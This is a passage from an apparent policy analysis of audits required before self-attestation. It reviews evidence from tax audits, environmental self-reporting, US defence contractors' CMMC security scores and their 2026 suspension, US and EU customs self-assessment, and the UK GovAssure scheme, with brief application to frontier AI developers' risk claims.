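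- In Pakistan, Best, Shah and Waseem, in *A Bird in the Hand*, studied random audits drawn from all companies that file value-added tax returns. Almost a third of the companies were evading tax, typically by more than 40 per cent, but an audit had no detectable effect on their later behaviour across more than ten measures.

The Finnish authority chose which companies to audit by risk, so some of them might have reported more profit the next year even without an audit. Agostini used several years of data on each firm to reduce the same problem. The Pakistani audits were random, which makes the absence of an effect harder to dismiss.

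One possible reason is that the authority in Pakistan collected little of what its auditors found. In a later summary of the study, Best reports that it recovered only 22 per cent of that amount. Companies also did not react to a change in the probability of an audit when the authority replaced random selection with a published rule for choosing whom to audit. However, the Norwegian taxpayers improved their reporting without any penalty, so weak collection cannot be the whole explanation.

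The result is also not typical of all companies in Pakistan. PIDE's *Tax Audits as Signals* describes another study there, covering random income tax audits of 55,000 firms over seven years. Small and medium-sized firms complied more straight after an audit.

### Thorough audits and cheap ones

The effect of an audit on later self-reports seems to depend a good deal on how much the auditors examine. *Do tax audits have a dynamic impact?* uses the tax filings of every business in Rwanda to compare comprehensive audits with narrow ones, which look at only part of a return. Companies reported more income and tax for three years after comprehensive audits. After narrow ones, they reported more at some points and less at others, and the net effect was negative.

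Beer, Erard and colleagues (2025), in *Tax Audits and Their Effects on Tax Compliance*, found a similar divide among small businesses in the United States. Face-to-face audits generally had strong positive effects on later compliance, while postal audits sometimes reduced it. Beer and colleagues cite average costs of $6,418 for a face-to-face audit and $564 for a postal one, so an authority that chooses postal audits to save money may get less honest reports.

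In both countries, officials probably chose who received which kind of audit, and they may have sent the narrow or postal audits to people who would have behaved differently anyway. But the results are consistent with the laboratory finding that ineffective audits lower later compliance. A regulator that requires audits before self-attestation but keeps them light to avoid burdening companies could therefore make self-reports worse.

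Several laboratory experiments found that people cheat more just after an audit, while most of the field studies found the opposite. Kasper and Rablen note that this difference matters for policy. An authority should carry out as many audits as it can if they increase later compliance, but if they reduce it, the authority should carry out few while making people think the risk of being audited is high.

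The UK study suggests a reason for the difference. In a typical experiment, participants receive a new income each round and the auditor keeps no information from earlier rounds. The audit therefore cannot give the authority the information that seems to have kept UK taxpayers honest, and it can affect later reports only through participants' guesses about the next audit. The kind of participant may matter too. Advani and colleagues mention two experiments in which students cheated more after an audit, and one with real taxpayers that found no such effect.

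So the field results are probably the better guide for a system that changes slowly. If a company replaces its systems so often that an old audit reveals little about them, its situation is closer to the students'.

### Environmental inspections and confessions

Environmental regulators can measure conduct more directly, because inspectors can visit a plant and look for violations. Kjetil Telle's *Monitoring and Enforcement of Environmental Regulations* (2013) describes a small randomised experiment in Norway, in which inspectors who audited firms on site found more violations than firms reported when they audited themselves. Because firms were randomly assigned to one type of audit or the other, the gap is a fair estimate of how much firms overstated their compliance on average. Telle calls the reporting evasive, although some firms may have missed violations that a trained inspector would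 see.

Telle also found no effect on compliance from announcing more frequent audits, whereas receiving an audit improved later compliance, which is a change in conduct. The announcement result conflicts with the success of the Danish letters, but a small experiment can easily miss a modest effect, and a general notice may worry people less than a letter addressed to them.

In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011), Michael Toffel and Jodi Short studied US plants that had disclosed their own violations to the Environmental Protection Agency and committed to self-policing. Regulators then moved inspections away from these plants. The plants went on to improve their compliance and environmental performance, so Toffel and Short concluded that inspecting them less was justified.

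This study is the closest of these to the bargain in an audit precondition, but the plants earned their lighter treatment by choosing to report their own violations. A manager who has already decided to clean up a plant is more likely to self-report, and the plant would then improve even if reporting had no effect. The study therefore shows that self-reporting can identify plants that will do better, but it cannot show, as a randomized experiment might, that self-reporting made them better.

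That may be enough for a regulator that only wants to know where to send its inspectors. It also suggests an alternative to requiring a clean audit. A company that reports its own faults and lets someone check that it has fixed them may be a safer candidate for self-attestation than one that has never reported any.

### The missing test

No published study appears to have tested an audit precondition directly. In a direct test, researchers would recruit organisations that want to self-attest and require a random half to pass an audit first. Later, inspectors would check a random sample from each half without warning. The researchers would also count the organisations that failed the audit or withdrew. The Gujarat experiment, in which researchers changed how auditors were chosen and paid, concerns the quality of the audit itself.

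In most of the studies above, the state imposed the audit, and a taxpayer who failed it went on filing self-reports as before. Under an audit precondition, a company that fails could lose the right to self-assess. That threat could make companies more honest than the taxpayers were, but it could also make them less open with the auditor, since a company whose contracts depend on passing has a stronger reason to hide its faults than a sole trader facing a bill for £2,314.

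The results are also hard to apply to frontier AI because nobody can measure the error in a risk judgement the way they can measure undeclared income. A person's income last year is already fixed when the audit begins. Bank statements and invoices record it, so two competent auditors should arrive at roughly the same figure.

When a developer claims that its model could not give serious help with a biological weapon, the claim covers anyone who might use the model, including people with more skill and time than the testers. An auditor who gets dangerous help from the model proves the developer wrong, but if the auditor fails, the model may be unable to give such help or the auditor may not have asked in the right way. Audits can therefore set a minimum for the developer's error but seldom a maximum. Tax audits also miss some income, but a tax auditor can at least compare what a person declares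 with their bank records.

Several years without an accident are also weak evidence that a developer's risk estimate is right. Suppose a developer puts the chance of a serious accident at one in a thousand a year, when the true chance is one in a hundred. The probability of five years without an accident would be 95 per cent, compared with 99.5 per cent if the developer were right.

Averages may also hide the few cases that matter most. In the UK audits, 4 per cent of non-compliant people owed more than £10,000, and they accounted for over 42 per cent of the missing tax. If serious errors about AI risk are similarly concentrated, an audit rule could make most developers' reports more accurate but leave most of the danger in place.

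There are also too few frontier developers for a convincing experiment. Suppose five of ten developers, chosen at random, had to pass an audit first, and later checks showed that all five reported accurately while three of the other five overstated. Even if the audits had no effect, all three overstatements would fall in the unaudited group by chance one time in twelve. The UK researchers needed tens of thousands of people to measure an effect that lasted five years.

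Some developer claims are more like reported income, because an auditor can check them. These include whether a company ran the tests it described, who had access to the model weights on a given date, and whether a safeguard was switched on. A regulator could use such claims to test directly whether audits change later self-reports, preferably with more companies than just the frontier developers. Auditors could also record whether each error looked deliberate. Christiansen (2024), in *Dynamic effects of tax audits and the role of intentions*, used such judgements from more than 17,000 random audits to group self-employed people by how willing they seemed to comply.

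## US defence contractors: self-scored security and the suspended certification

Computer security is harder to audit than last year's income but much easier than AI risk. An auditor can check whether a company scans its network for weak points, and the US Department of Defense has a scale that combines 110 such findings into one score. Since November 2020, suppliers that handle sensitive data have had to calculate their own score and file it with the Department. The Department later set up a certification programme so that outsiders would check the scores, but it suspended those checks in July 2026, before most contracts required them.

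### From 110 requirements to one score

NIST SP 800-171 sets requirements for protecting controlled unclassified information, which includes some engineering drawings. The requirements cover matters ranging from who may log in to who escorts visitors. NIST breaks each requirement into objectives. A company meets the requirement only if it has evidence for every objective, and draft policies do not count as evidence.

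The scoring rules in the Federal Register start at 110 and subtract more points for more dangerous gaps:

| Points lost | What the gap could do | Number of requirements |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Let an intruder exploit the network or remove data | 42 |
| 3 or 5 | The same, but half-finished work earns some credit (multi-factor login and encryption) | 2 |
| 3 | Cause specific, confined harm | 14 |
| 1 | Cause limited or indirect harm | 51 |
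| None | Without a written security plan, nobody can complete the assessment | 1 |

A company with a written security plan and nothing else would lose 313 points, which is why the scale runs down to −203.

Suppose a company doesn't fully meet eight of the 110 requirements. It doesn't scan for vulnerabilities (5 points), and it gives too many employees administrator rights (3). It requires a second login factor only for remote and privileged users (3). It encrypts its data, but with a product that lacks the required federal validation (3). It also misses four one-point requirements, such as testing its plan for responding to a breach. The company loses 18 points and scores 92 out of 110.

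Two honest assessors can disagree about such a score. They may count a requirement as met if it doesn't apply, or if the deficiency is temporary and the company can show progress on a plan to fix it. If this company's scanner broke down in spring and a new one is on order, a lenient assessor might award 97. But such disagreements can't plausibly explain MORSECORP's 246-point gap. Even if two assessors disagreed about all 42 requirements that always carry a five-point deduction, their scores would be only 210 points apart.

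### Posting the score and signing for it

Companies post their scores in the Supplier Performance Risk System, a government database. The Department of Defense (2024) explained in its certification rule that a score must be posted by the time a contract is awarded and can be at most three years old. Main contractors must confirm that their subcontractors have a score on file. Government assessors may ask for full access to a supplier's premises, systems and staff, but in most cases the only check is whether a score exists.

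The certification programme also requires a company official to affirm, after each assessment and then once a year, that the company has implemented all the requirements for its level and will keep them in place. If an affirmation is missing, the assessment lapses. The Department verifies that the official has submitted the affirmation, which is much easier than verifying that it is true.

A named signatory may still make a difference in court, because an official who signs every year will find it harder to claim later that nobody senior knew about the company's security. The signature doesn't help much if the official relies on a score from the IT department and never sees the evidence behind it.

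### The certification levels

The Department announced the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) in 2019 to move away from self-attestation. Suppliers complained about the cost and complexity of the first version. In 2021 the Department cut the number of levels from five to three and let more companies assess themselves, as MeriTalk (2026) recounts. The final rule had four possible outcomes:

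| Status | Requirements | Who assesses | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 15 basic ones | The company | Every year |
| Level 2 (self-assessed) | The 110 in NIST SP 800-171 | The company | Every three years |
| Level 2 (certified) | The same 110 | A private assessment organisation that the company hires | Every three years |
| Level 3 | 24 more, against skilled and persistent attackers | Government assessors | Every three years |

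All four also involve a yearly affirmation.

A company needs at least 88 points, 80 per cent of the maximum, to get conditional Level 2 status before it has closed every gap. The company with 92 points has enough but still doesn't qualify, because it may postpone only one-point requirements and the validation of encryption that it already uses. It first has to start scanning, restrict administrator rights and extend its second login factor to everyone. Its score is then 103, and it has 180 days to close the other five gaps. If it misses the deadline, its status expires, and it can't win new contracts that require Level 2 for that system until it qualifies again.

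These rules give a self-assessing company a stronger reason to overstate its score. Under the older rules, a company with gaps needed a plan for closing them, but NIST set no explicit time limit. Since November 2025, contracts have been able to require Level 2 status, so a company that honestly reports 85 may lose the work to one that reports 88. A self-assessing company also judges for itself whether it has closed its gaps after 180 days.

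### Where the audit comes first

Level 2 certification comes close to requiring an audit before attestation, because a company can't affirm a certificate until an outside assessor has awarded it. The self-assessed version of Level 2 requires no audit before the attestation. The government may assess the company later, and its findings override the company's own, but most companies could go from one contract to the next without an outside assessment.

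The buyer chooses between self-assessment and an outside assessment based on the information involved. According to *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit agency, companies handling defence-related controlled information would need the outside assessment, while others could assess themselves.

Level 3 has the strictest rule about order, but the rule makes one audit a condition for another. A company must hold final, not conditional, Level 2 certification for the systems in question before government assessors will start. The assessors may recheck any Level 2 requirement, and if they find one unmet, they can pause or end the assessment. The company needs a new Level 2 assessment before each Level 3 renewal, and its official must affirm compliance with both levels every year.

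Outside certification also produces more detailed records. The assessor files a result for every objective, whereas a self-assessing company files little more than a total score, such as 105. If that score rises to 110 a year later, the Department can't tell from the database which gaps the company claims to have closed, so only the detailed results can serve as a baseline for later reports.

Self-assessing and externally assessed companies both have to keep their evidence for six years. For an outside assessment, the company must also compute a hash of each file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and the assessor uploads the codes to a government system. The Department could ask self-assessing companies for the same detailed results and codes. The codes would reveal whether a company had altered its evidence after an investigation began, though they would not prove that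 the evidence was genuine in the first place.

### How far posted scores overstate

No published figure appears to show what share of suppliers overstate their scores, or by how much. In 2019 the Department's inspector general found that contractors did not consistently implement the requirements for protecting controlled information. GAO cites this audit as the reason for the certification programme but gives no percentages. Suppliers did not have to post scores at the time of the audit, so it can't show how much they overstated them, but it does show that some companies fell short of requirements they had in effect claimed to meet when they bid for contracts.

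The Department of Defense's own assessors have better evidence, having examined 357 companies and other entities, including the largest contractors, against the same NIST standard by October 2024. The Department reports that number in its rule but does not say how the results compared with the companies' own scores. Even a full comparison would not represent the average supplier, because the assessors prioritised critical programmes, known threats and requests from the Department's leaders.

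If the Department had picked 357 suppliers at random instead, it could have estimated the share that overstate their scores to within about five percentage points. It could get a rougher estimate by comparing the scores that companies posted before an outside assessment with what the assessor found. Companies that volunteered early for certification were probably better prepared than most, so this estimate might be too low.

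Arnold & Porter's *DOJ's Civil-Cyber Fraud Initiative Strikes Again* (2025) counts MORSECORP's False Claims Act settlement as the ninth since the Justice Department began its campaign against cybersecurity fraud in 2021, and the third about the NIST requirements. The department reports that from January 2018 to January 2021 the company had no consolidated security plan for each of its systems. Alston & Bird's *DOJ Settles False Claims Act Case with MORSECORP over Cybersecurity Program* says that period ended on 21 January 2021, the day the company posted its score of 104. The company had only just written down how its systems were protected, so it is unlikely to have assessed them carefully before posting the score.

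MORSECORP posted a corrected score of 57 in June 2023, according to an article on the legal site JD Supra. If this score and the consultant's −142 were both right, the company closed 199 points of the gap between its claimed and actual scores by improving its security over eleven months, and the other 47 by lowering its claim. The improvement was good for the government, although the Department was relying on a false score in the meantime. The company was still 31 points short of what conditional Level 2 status would later require.

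In the largest settlement so far, on 3 November 2026, ILC Dover and a sister company agreed to pay $13 million over contracts with the Army, the Missile Defense Agency and NASA. Legal 500's *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors* (2026) describes allegations that the companies lacked security plans for much of the period from 2018 to 2024 and used a cloud provider without making sure it met the required standard. It also mentions a failure to submit accurate assessments, whereas Steptoe's *The Cost Of Cyber Noncompliance* (2026) describes a failure to conduct and submit required assessments at all. If Steptoe's account is the fuller one, this was partly a case of missing reports, which the Department could have noticed by checking its own database.

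These cases show that serious overstatement happens, but not how often. The MORSECORP and ILC Dover cases both began with a whistleblower. A false score leads to a settlement only if someone notices it, reports it, and has enough evidence for the government to think it can show that the company knew. The cases also overrepresent large gaps, since few lawyers would spend years pursuing a company that reported a score of 96 when the correct score was 92.

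The small number of settlements also does not mean that most scores are accurate. PreVeil, which sells compliance software to defence suppliers, estimates that about 80,000 companies would need an assessment. Even if all 357 entities that the government examined were among them, it had checked fewer than one in 200. If these checks were the only way to catch false scores, a penalty would have to be about 200 times the gain to deter a company that cared only about money. In practice, the risk that employees will talk probably deters companies more than government assessors do.

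### What certification costs

The cost figures differ by a factor of more than 100, mainly because they cover different things. When the Department revised the programme in 2021, it estimated that an assessment would cost between $4,042 and $117,768, depending on the type. MeriTalk reports that the Small Business Administration's estimates, which the Department cited when it suspended outside certification, are far higher. It also reports that Lyndon Lattie, who runs the five-person company SmartCert, told a House subcommittee about a quote that falls between the two agencies' estimates.

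| Amount | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|
| $4,042 to $117,768 | An assessment, depending on type | Department estimate, in GAO |
| $30,000 to $50,000 | An assessment of one company | PreVeil |
| Just under $200,000 | Preparation, outside assessor and any fixes for a five-person company | Lattie, in MeriTalk |
| About $388,600 | A small business that may assess itself | Small Business Administration, in MeriTalk |
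| $593,800 | A small business that needs outside certification | Small Business Administration, in MeriTalk |

According to Small Business Administration figures, a small company that is allowed to assess itself still spends about 65 per cent as much as one that needs certification. If the two groups of companies are otherwise similar, outside certification adds about $205,000, and suspending it leaves most of the cost in place.

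Much of the remaining cost presumably comes from the security measures themselves. The certification programme did not create the duty to have them, since the Department has required the 110 measures since 2016. A supplier that has to buy many of them to pass an assessment has probably been falling short of its contracts, perhaps without knowing it. The bill can still be a reason for a company of five people to leave defence work, but the full $593,800 overstates the cost of checking whether a company is telling the truth.

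PreVeil also says that consultants have typically charged $40,000 to $70,000 to prepare the documents for an assessment, which is as much as the assessment itself costs, or more. PreVeil sells software that does this work for $3,500 a year, so it has a reason to make the consultants look expensive.

### Too few assessors

According to GAO, there were 92 authorised assessment organisations and 633 certified assessors in December 2025, and 290 of the assessors were qualified to lead a team. Another 14 organisations had passed the government's security assessment and were waiting for authorisation, and 14 more had yet to take it. The government centre that assesses these organisations also carries out Level 3 assessments and checks individual suppliers, so it can't easily speed up one of these jobs without slowing the others.

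Whether 92 organisations are enough depends on which companies need them. The Department expected about 8,350 medium and large companies to need outside certification. It forecast 135 assessments in the programme's first year, 673 in the second, 2,252 in the third and 4,452 in the fourth. For 92 organisations, that would have meant about seven assessments each in the second year and 48 each in the fourth, which looks hard but possible if the number of assessors kept growing.

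The forecast appears to leave out small businesses, which make up roughly three-quarters of the defence industry. If all of PreVeil's 80,000 companies needed an assessment every three years, each of the 92 organisations would have to complete about 290 a year, more than one every working day. At a more realistic rate of one a month, the country would need about 2,200 organisations. *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates* (Host, 2026) similarly cites experts who say the Department needs thousands of assessors, not around 100.

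In March 2026, four months before the suspension, GAO warned that the Department had no documented plan for a shortage of assessors. Officials said the problem was outside their control and that they could waive the assessment requirement where necessary. GAO objected that waivers would not create more assessors and that frequent use could defeat the programme's purpose. The Department accepted GAO's recommendation to plan for such risks.

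GAO also noted that the criteria were already out of date. NIST had published a new revision of its standard in May 2024, but the certification programme still used the previous one. The bodies that accredit and train assessors said they might need up to a year to update their courses and exams after a change in the rules.

If a company has to wait a year for an assessor, its lack of a certificate is weak evidence of poor security, and the large companies that booked early gain an advantage unrelated to how well they protect data.

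### The suspension and the review

The Department had planned to require outside Level 2 certification for many contracts from 10 November 2026. Its chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, suspended that plan on 13 July, saying that high costs, a severe shortage of assessors and complicated timetables were driving small and new companies away from defence work, according to MeriTalk's *DOD CMMC Task Force Seeks Industry Input on Cybersecurity Reforms* (2026). Air University's *War Department Changes Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Requirements* adds that she relied on data including recent reports from the Small Business Administration.

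The suspension also covered Level 3, so the strict rule that one audit must precede another no longer applied. The National Law Review explains that buying offices had to remove both kinds of requirement from tenders already under way. The Department of War's *About CMMC* (2026) confirms that the self-assessments, the yearly affirmations, the 180-day limit and the duty to protect the data remain.

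A task force then had 60 days to review the programme. Its members came from several of the Department's offices, the Small Business Administration and the White House, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon task force to review CMMC hits the ground running* (2026). Davies would not name them or say how many there were, but promised to publish their report. According to a notice from the SBA Office of Advocacy (2026), the Department's request for comments asked companies how it could make better use of self-attestation, which is close to the opposite of the programme's purpose in 2019.

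On 3 September, before the 60 days were over, the Department's head of contracting policy issued a formal instruction, known as a class deviation, telling contracting officers to remove outside assessments from open tenders and existing contracts but keep the basic security duties. MeriTalk describes this as turning a temporary pause into a binding instruction. Companies that had already paid for certification could no longer count on it to set them apart from competitors that had only assessed themselves.

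Davies described the review's early findings at a conference on 9 September. The Department had received more than 1,100 responses, and over half favoured a pause and some kind of reform. Responding was voluntary, and a company with a large bill is more likely to write in than one that passed its assessment without trouble. The group favouring a pause and reform also included both people who wanted to abolish outside assessment and people who only wanted to repair it.

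She mainly concluded that "Compliance doesn't equal security", since an assessment describes a single moment, and that the rules burden small companies more. Her other main conclusion was that the programme had not dealt properly with factories, where production-line machines need different protection from office computers.

Both points about security have some merit. A company can meet all 110 requirements in March and be easy to break into by June. But the self-assessment every three years, which the Department kept, also describes security at a single moment. If the main worry is that companies change between assessments, more frequent checks would help more than removing the outside assessor. The point about factories is a reason to rewrite some of the requirements, whoever assesses compliance.

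Supporters of outside assessment have made concessions too. The Cyber AB, which accredits the assessors and would lose much of its role if outside assessment disappeared, argued in its response that a private market for assessments is the opposite of bureaucracy. But it also supported changes to reduce unnecessary cost, duplicate documents and inconsistent interpretations of the rules. Its admission that interpretations vary weakens the case for outside assessment, because a certificate is worth less if another assessor would have refused it.

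PreVeil proposed a compromise in which larger companies would keep outside certification and small ones would assess themselves, store auditable evidence and face real consequences for false statements. It cites inflated scores and False Claims Act settlements as proof that self-assessment without consequences doesn't work. Settlements alone can't establish that, for the reasons given above, and companies like MORSECORP did face consequences, though late. Still, the proposal has the practical advantage that an inspector could check the stored evidence of a few hundred small companies each year, without needing enough assessors for all 80,000.

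The task force outlined its steps for reform in October. On 18 November, Lattie told the House Small Business Subcommittee on Contracting and Infrastructure that the task force had found that clearer marking of controlled information offered the best chance of reducing the number of companies that face these costs. If officials label a whole set of drawings as controlled when only two are sensitive, every workshop that receives the set has to protect all of it.

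Allison Giddens, who co-owns a precision manufacturer in Georgia, told the same hearing that this makes it hard to find subcontractors for specialised work such as heat treatment. Engineering drawings are hard to redact without removing details the subcontractors need. She wanted agencies to mark information accurately at the source and to answer subcontractors' questions by a fixed deadline. Lattie and another witness proposed secure online workspaces where small suppliers could use the data without building their own systems to store it.

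Lattie said the Department should "aim the bar at the information that matters" and help small companies to clear it. He did not ask for weaker security. Better marking could also ease the shortage of assessors and make outside assessment more practical, if far fewer companies needed it. But better marking would not make the scores that the remaining companies post more accurate.

The pause was still in force at the time of the hearing, and no decision to restore or abolish outside assessment appears to have followed. For now, a supplier with controlled information scores itself against a pass mark of 88, and one of its officials affirms the result each year. The pass mark gives companies a reason to overstate their scores, and the suspended outside assessments would have caught many of those that did.

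## Customs, health and government departments: audits before and after self-assessment

Customs authorities have more experience than the US Department of Defense of examining a company first and relying on its own checks afterwards. They also depend heavily on self-reports, because every import declaration is the importer's own account of what the goods are, what they are worth and so how much duty it owes. Government departments that report on their own computer security usually rate themselves first, and an auditor may later compare the rating with the evidence.

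### The American shortcut from audit to self-assessment

US Customs announced a trial of self-assessment in 1998 and ended it in April 2002 because too few importers took part. The replacement, Importer Self-Assessment (ISA), opened that June. According to a Federal Register (2002) notice, an applicant needed two years of importing experience and full membership of the Customs-Trade Partnership Against Terrorism (CTPAT), a voluntary supply-chain security scheme. The applicant also had to sign an agreement to set up internal controls, test them periodically and disclose any material errors it found.

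Officials then judged whether the applicant was ready. They might visit, but according to the notice the visit "will not be an audit and will not involve extensive testing". An importer that passed this fairly light review became exempt from comprehensive compliance audits, even if no customs auditor had ever examined it.

Ten years later, U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *Expansion of Importer Self-Assessment Program To Include Qualified Importers* (2012) first made a passed audit an official route into the program. In this audit, called the Focused Assessment, customs auditors study a company's organisation and internal controls and decide whether its imports are an acceptable risk. A company that had passed could skip the usual application meeting, where officials review an applicant's controls and follow selected imports from purchase order to payment, because Customs considered the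 audit more rigorous. The audit was optional, and other companies could still apply through the meeting.

The twelve-month limit in the 2012 rule is a deadline for applying, not a validity period. Membership had no end date, and Customs planned no routine audits or site visits, although it could still audit a specific problem. A company's first annual letter confirming that it met the requirements was due two years after it joined. For example, if an importer received its audit report in January 2013, applied in December and joined in March 2014, its first letter would have been due around March 2016, more than three years after the audit.

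In the meantime the importer had to test itself at least once a year, following a written plan that set out how it assessed risk, how many items it would sample and who would review the results. It had to keep those results for three years, down from five under the original rules. In its annual letter to Customs, the importer was also meant to report business changes that might affect its imports.

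Customs could remove a company from the programme for breaking the agreement or the law, or for failing to take reasonable care. It first had to send the company a written notice setting out the facts. The company had ten days to appeal and normally stayed in the programme until an official decided the appeal. Customs could remove a company immediately if the breach was wilful or if public health or safety required it.

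Membership resembled the lenient group in Harrington's model because members faced fewer audits. But some of its benefits, such as faster cargo release and free trade data, are worth as much to an honest importer as to a dishonest one. Unlike the firms in Harrington's model, an honest company would therefore have had something to lose if its membership ended.

Another benefit was a reasonable way to treat honest mistakes, but it gave careless members little reason to look for them. If officials noticed a possible violation with no sign of fraud, and no investigation was under way, they wrote to the member and gave it 30 days to file a "prior disclosure", a confession that normally reduces the penalty. In Kaplow and Shavell's model, violators confess because staying silent is riskier. An ISA member that stayed silent about an honest error risked less, since it would probably hear from Customs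 in time to confess anyway.

### What the inspector general found

The best outside review of the programme is the DHS Office of Inspector General's *Customs and Border Protection's Importer Self-Assessment Program* (2010). By fiscal year 2009 the programme had 195 importers, which brought in about $288 billion of goods, or 17 per cent of all US imports. Customs reported that these importers complied with trade law 99.5 per cent of the time, against 98.5 per cent for all US importers.

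Members therefore had about a third of the general error rate. A customs declaration is a self-report, so this is the nearest thing to a measure of how accurate self-reports are in such a programme. But the inspector general noted that the comparison could not show whether membership caused the difference. The programme was designed for importers with strong controls, and many of them may have had an error rate of 0.5 per cent before they joined.

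Even if membership made declarations more accurate, the figure would provide little evidence about audits. Between December 2005 and 2008, Customs informally recruited 13 importers because they had passed a Focused Assessment. If no others entered that way, these 13 made up at most one member in fifteen. The rest had gone through the ordinary review, which Customs said in 2009 did not include substantive testing of the applicant's controls.

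The inspector general objected to the recruitment of the 13 importers. His office thought that a Focused Assessment relied on historical information about an importer's compliance, so it did not establish that the importer's controls were sound when it joined. Customs suspended the practice in 2008 and began to re-examine those importers. By April 2010 it had finished six reviews. One importer had inadequate controls for continuing self-assessment and withdrew voluntarily. Customs planned two more reviews and had not scheduled any for the other five importers.

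These six reviews are a rare direct check on companies that entered self-assessment through a passed audit. One failure in six reviews is too little evidence for a firm conclusion. If the six were a random sample of such companies, the true failure rate could be anywhere from under 1 per cent to about 64 per cent. The reviews also examined controls. A company can have poor controls and still file accurate declarations for a while, especially if it imports the same few products every month.

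In the 2010 report, the inspector general treated a passed audit as evidence about the past, whereas Customs, in the 2012 rule, regarded it as a more thorough test than the alternative. Both can be right, because an audit can examine last year's imports in great detail and still miss that the company changed its customs broker in January.

Oversight after entry was even weaker. Customs' account managers did not routinely ask for the results of members' annual self-tests, because there was too much material and the managers lacked the skills to analyse it. Officials at individual ports were responsible for 47 of the 195 importers and had no written procedures for overseeing them. The inspector general judged that these officials did not exercise sufficient oversight in 2009, although the national account managers who handled the other 148 did.

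So for much of the programme's early life, importers tested themselves and Customs usually did not read the results. In the incentive model, this means a low chance of detection between audits. It also means the government collected little of the data that would show whether the tests were accurate. Customs agreed with all four of the inspector general's recommendations, but his office considered its responses incomplete on the two about verifying applicants' controls and reviewing the self-tests.

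### From ISA to its successor

The programme kept growing and had 298 members in May 2014, according to U.S. Customs and Border Protection's fact sheet *Importer Self-Assessment* (2014). Members accounted for about 23 per cent of the value of US imports but only 11 per cent of the entries filed. Petroleum companies accounted for roughly 40 per cent of the members' import value. Customs also reported that a "significant number" of companies had joined by passing an audit, but did not give the number.

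To attract smaller importers, Customs began a trial in 2013 in which private brokers reviewed an importer's application and its ability to test itself before officials did. Customs chose nine brokers at random from the 22 that applied. If it had also randomly assigned importers to either an audit or the ordinary review, it could have measured what the audit contributed.

In August 2021 an official said Customs would formally end ISA and fully launch a successor within its supply-chain security scheme (International Trade Today, *CBP Working to Make Trade Compliance in CTPAT Official, End ISA Program*, 2021). At that point all of the successor's members had come from ISA.

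The new programme requires more evidence. Applicants submit their risk assessments, the results of their own periodic testing and a history of the errors they have disclosed, according to U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *Customs-Trade Partnership Against Terrorism (CTPAT) and CTPAT Trade Compliance Program; Correction* (2022). In 2002, the annual letter only had to name a contact and confirm that the company still met the requirements. It must now summarise the year's self-testing results and any corrections made to earlier declarations. Officials can compare these summaries from year to year, but the company still writes them.

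The description does not mention a passed customs audit as a condition of entry. Entry does require good standing in the security scheme, so a company that loses its place there may well lose the right to monitor itself too. GAO (2026) found that 480 companies, about 4 per cent of participants in the security scheme, had been involved in at least one security incident, such as a shipment containing smuggled narcotics. Such incidents can lead to suspension or removal, so a member might lose its privileges without anyone examining its declarations. However, they do not measure false reporting, since smugglers can hide drugs in an honest company's container.

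### Self-assessment in EU customs law

The European Union is stricter about who may self-assess. Under *Article 185 Self-assessment* of the Union Customs Code, a customs authority may allow a company to carry out some customs formalities, calculate the duty it owes and perform certain controls under official supervision. Only an "authorised economic operator for customs simplifications" may apply, so a company must first obtain that status and then get separate approval to self-assess.

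EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, gives the entry test for that status. The company must have:

- no serious or repeated breaches of customs or tax rules, and no record of serious crime connected with its business
- a high level of control over its operations and the flow of its goods, backed by records that customs officers can check
- enough financial strength to meet its commitments
- practical competence or professional qualifications in the relevant work

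The customs authority examines these points itself, normally within 120 days of accepting the application. It may extend this period if the applicant asks for time to correct a problem. The extension is sensible if most of the improvement comes from those who had something to correct, as in the UK tax audits.

The EU rule comes closer than ISA to making an audit a condition of self-assessment. The code does not call the examination an audit or require an outside auditor, but customs officers can count as independent in the sense used here.

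The status has no expiry date by default. The company must tell the authority without delay about anything that might affect its authorisation, and the authority must monitor whether the company still meets the conditions. If the company is less than three years old, the authority monitors it closely for the first year after authorisation. A company that replaces its record-keeping system should therefore report the change at once, whereas an ISA member might have waited for its next annual letter. The weakness is that the authority depends on the company to recognise that the change matters.

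Under EU law, if a company stops meeting a condition, the authority revokes its status, usually from the date the company receives the decision. If the company supplied incorrect or incomplete information, knew or should have known this, and would otherwise have received a different decision, the authority annuls the status back to the day it began. A company that hid a serious tax offence when it applied in 2020 and was caught in 2024 would lose the status for all four years. A false application therefore becomes riskier the longer the company relies on it.

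In the EU, a company normally loses its status even if it appeals, while an ISA member usually kept its privileges until the appeal was over. The EU rule gives a company less reason to contest a sound decision, but it makes it more important that the authority gets the facts right the first time. The authority must normally let the company respond before deciding, and must suspend the decision if it has good reason to think the decision is unlawful or likely to cause irreparable damage.

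Authorised operators get fewer physical and document-based checks than other companies. Customs officers may still examine a declaration after releasing the goods, including at the company's premises. These later checks could show how often authorised operators misstate what they owe, compared with similar companies without the status. No such comparison appears to have been published for self-assessment under Article 185.

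The quality of the entry test also seems to vary. The European Court of Auditors (2023) examined how the Commission and member states run the authorised operator programme. Its report's title, repeated in the European Commission's *The Authorised Economic Operators* (2023), includes the phrase "uneven implementation". Uneven practice matters more here than in a purely national scheme, because every member state has to recognise a status granted by any other. The code makes it harder for a company to pick a lenient authority by requiring it to apply where it keeps its main customs accounts.

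These rules come from the code as adopted in 2013. In March 2024 the European Parliament (2024) adopted its position on a regulation that would repeal and replace the code.

### GovAssure

Arrangements like these are hard to apply to government departments, because a tax office has to keep operating whether or not it has passed an audit. Under the British government's GovAssure scheme, which the Cabinet Office launched in 2023, departments assess their own cyber security before an outside reviewer examines it.

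A department starts by describing its essential services and identifying the computer systems they depend on. Each system in scope gets one of two target profiles, a baseline or a more demanding one for systems that face greater threats. The profiles come from the National Cyber Security Centre's Cyber Assessment Framework, which consists of about 40 outcomes, such as controlling who can access a system or being able to restore it after an attack.

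The department's staff then decide whether they have achieved each outcome, and for some outcomes they can claim partial achievement. An independent reviewer examines the evidence, questions staff and reaches a separate view. The process ends with a report and an improvement plan.

If a department claims 30 outcomes and the reviewer confirms 22, the department has overstated its results by eight. The government could add up these differences across departments and see whether they shrink in later rounds. This design measures overstatement well because the department commits to its claims before the reviewer arrives.

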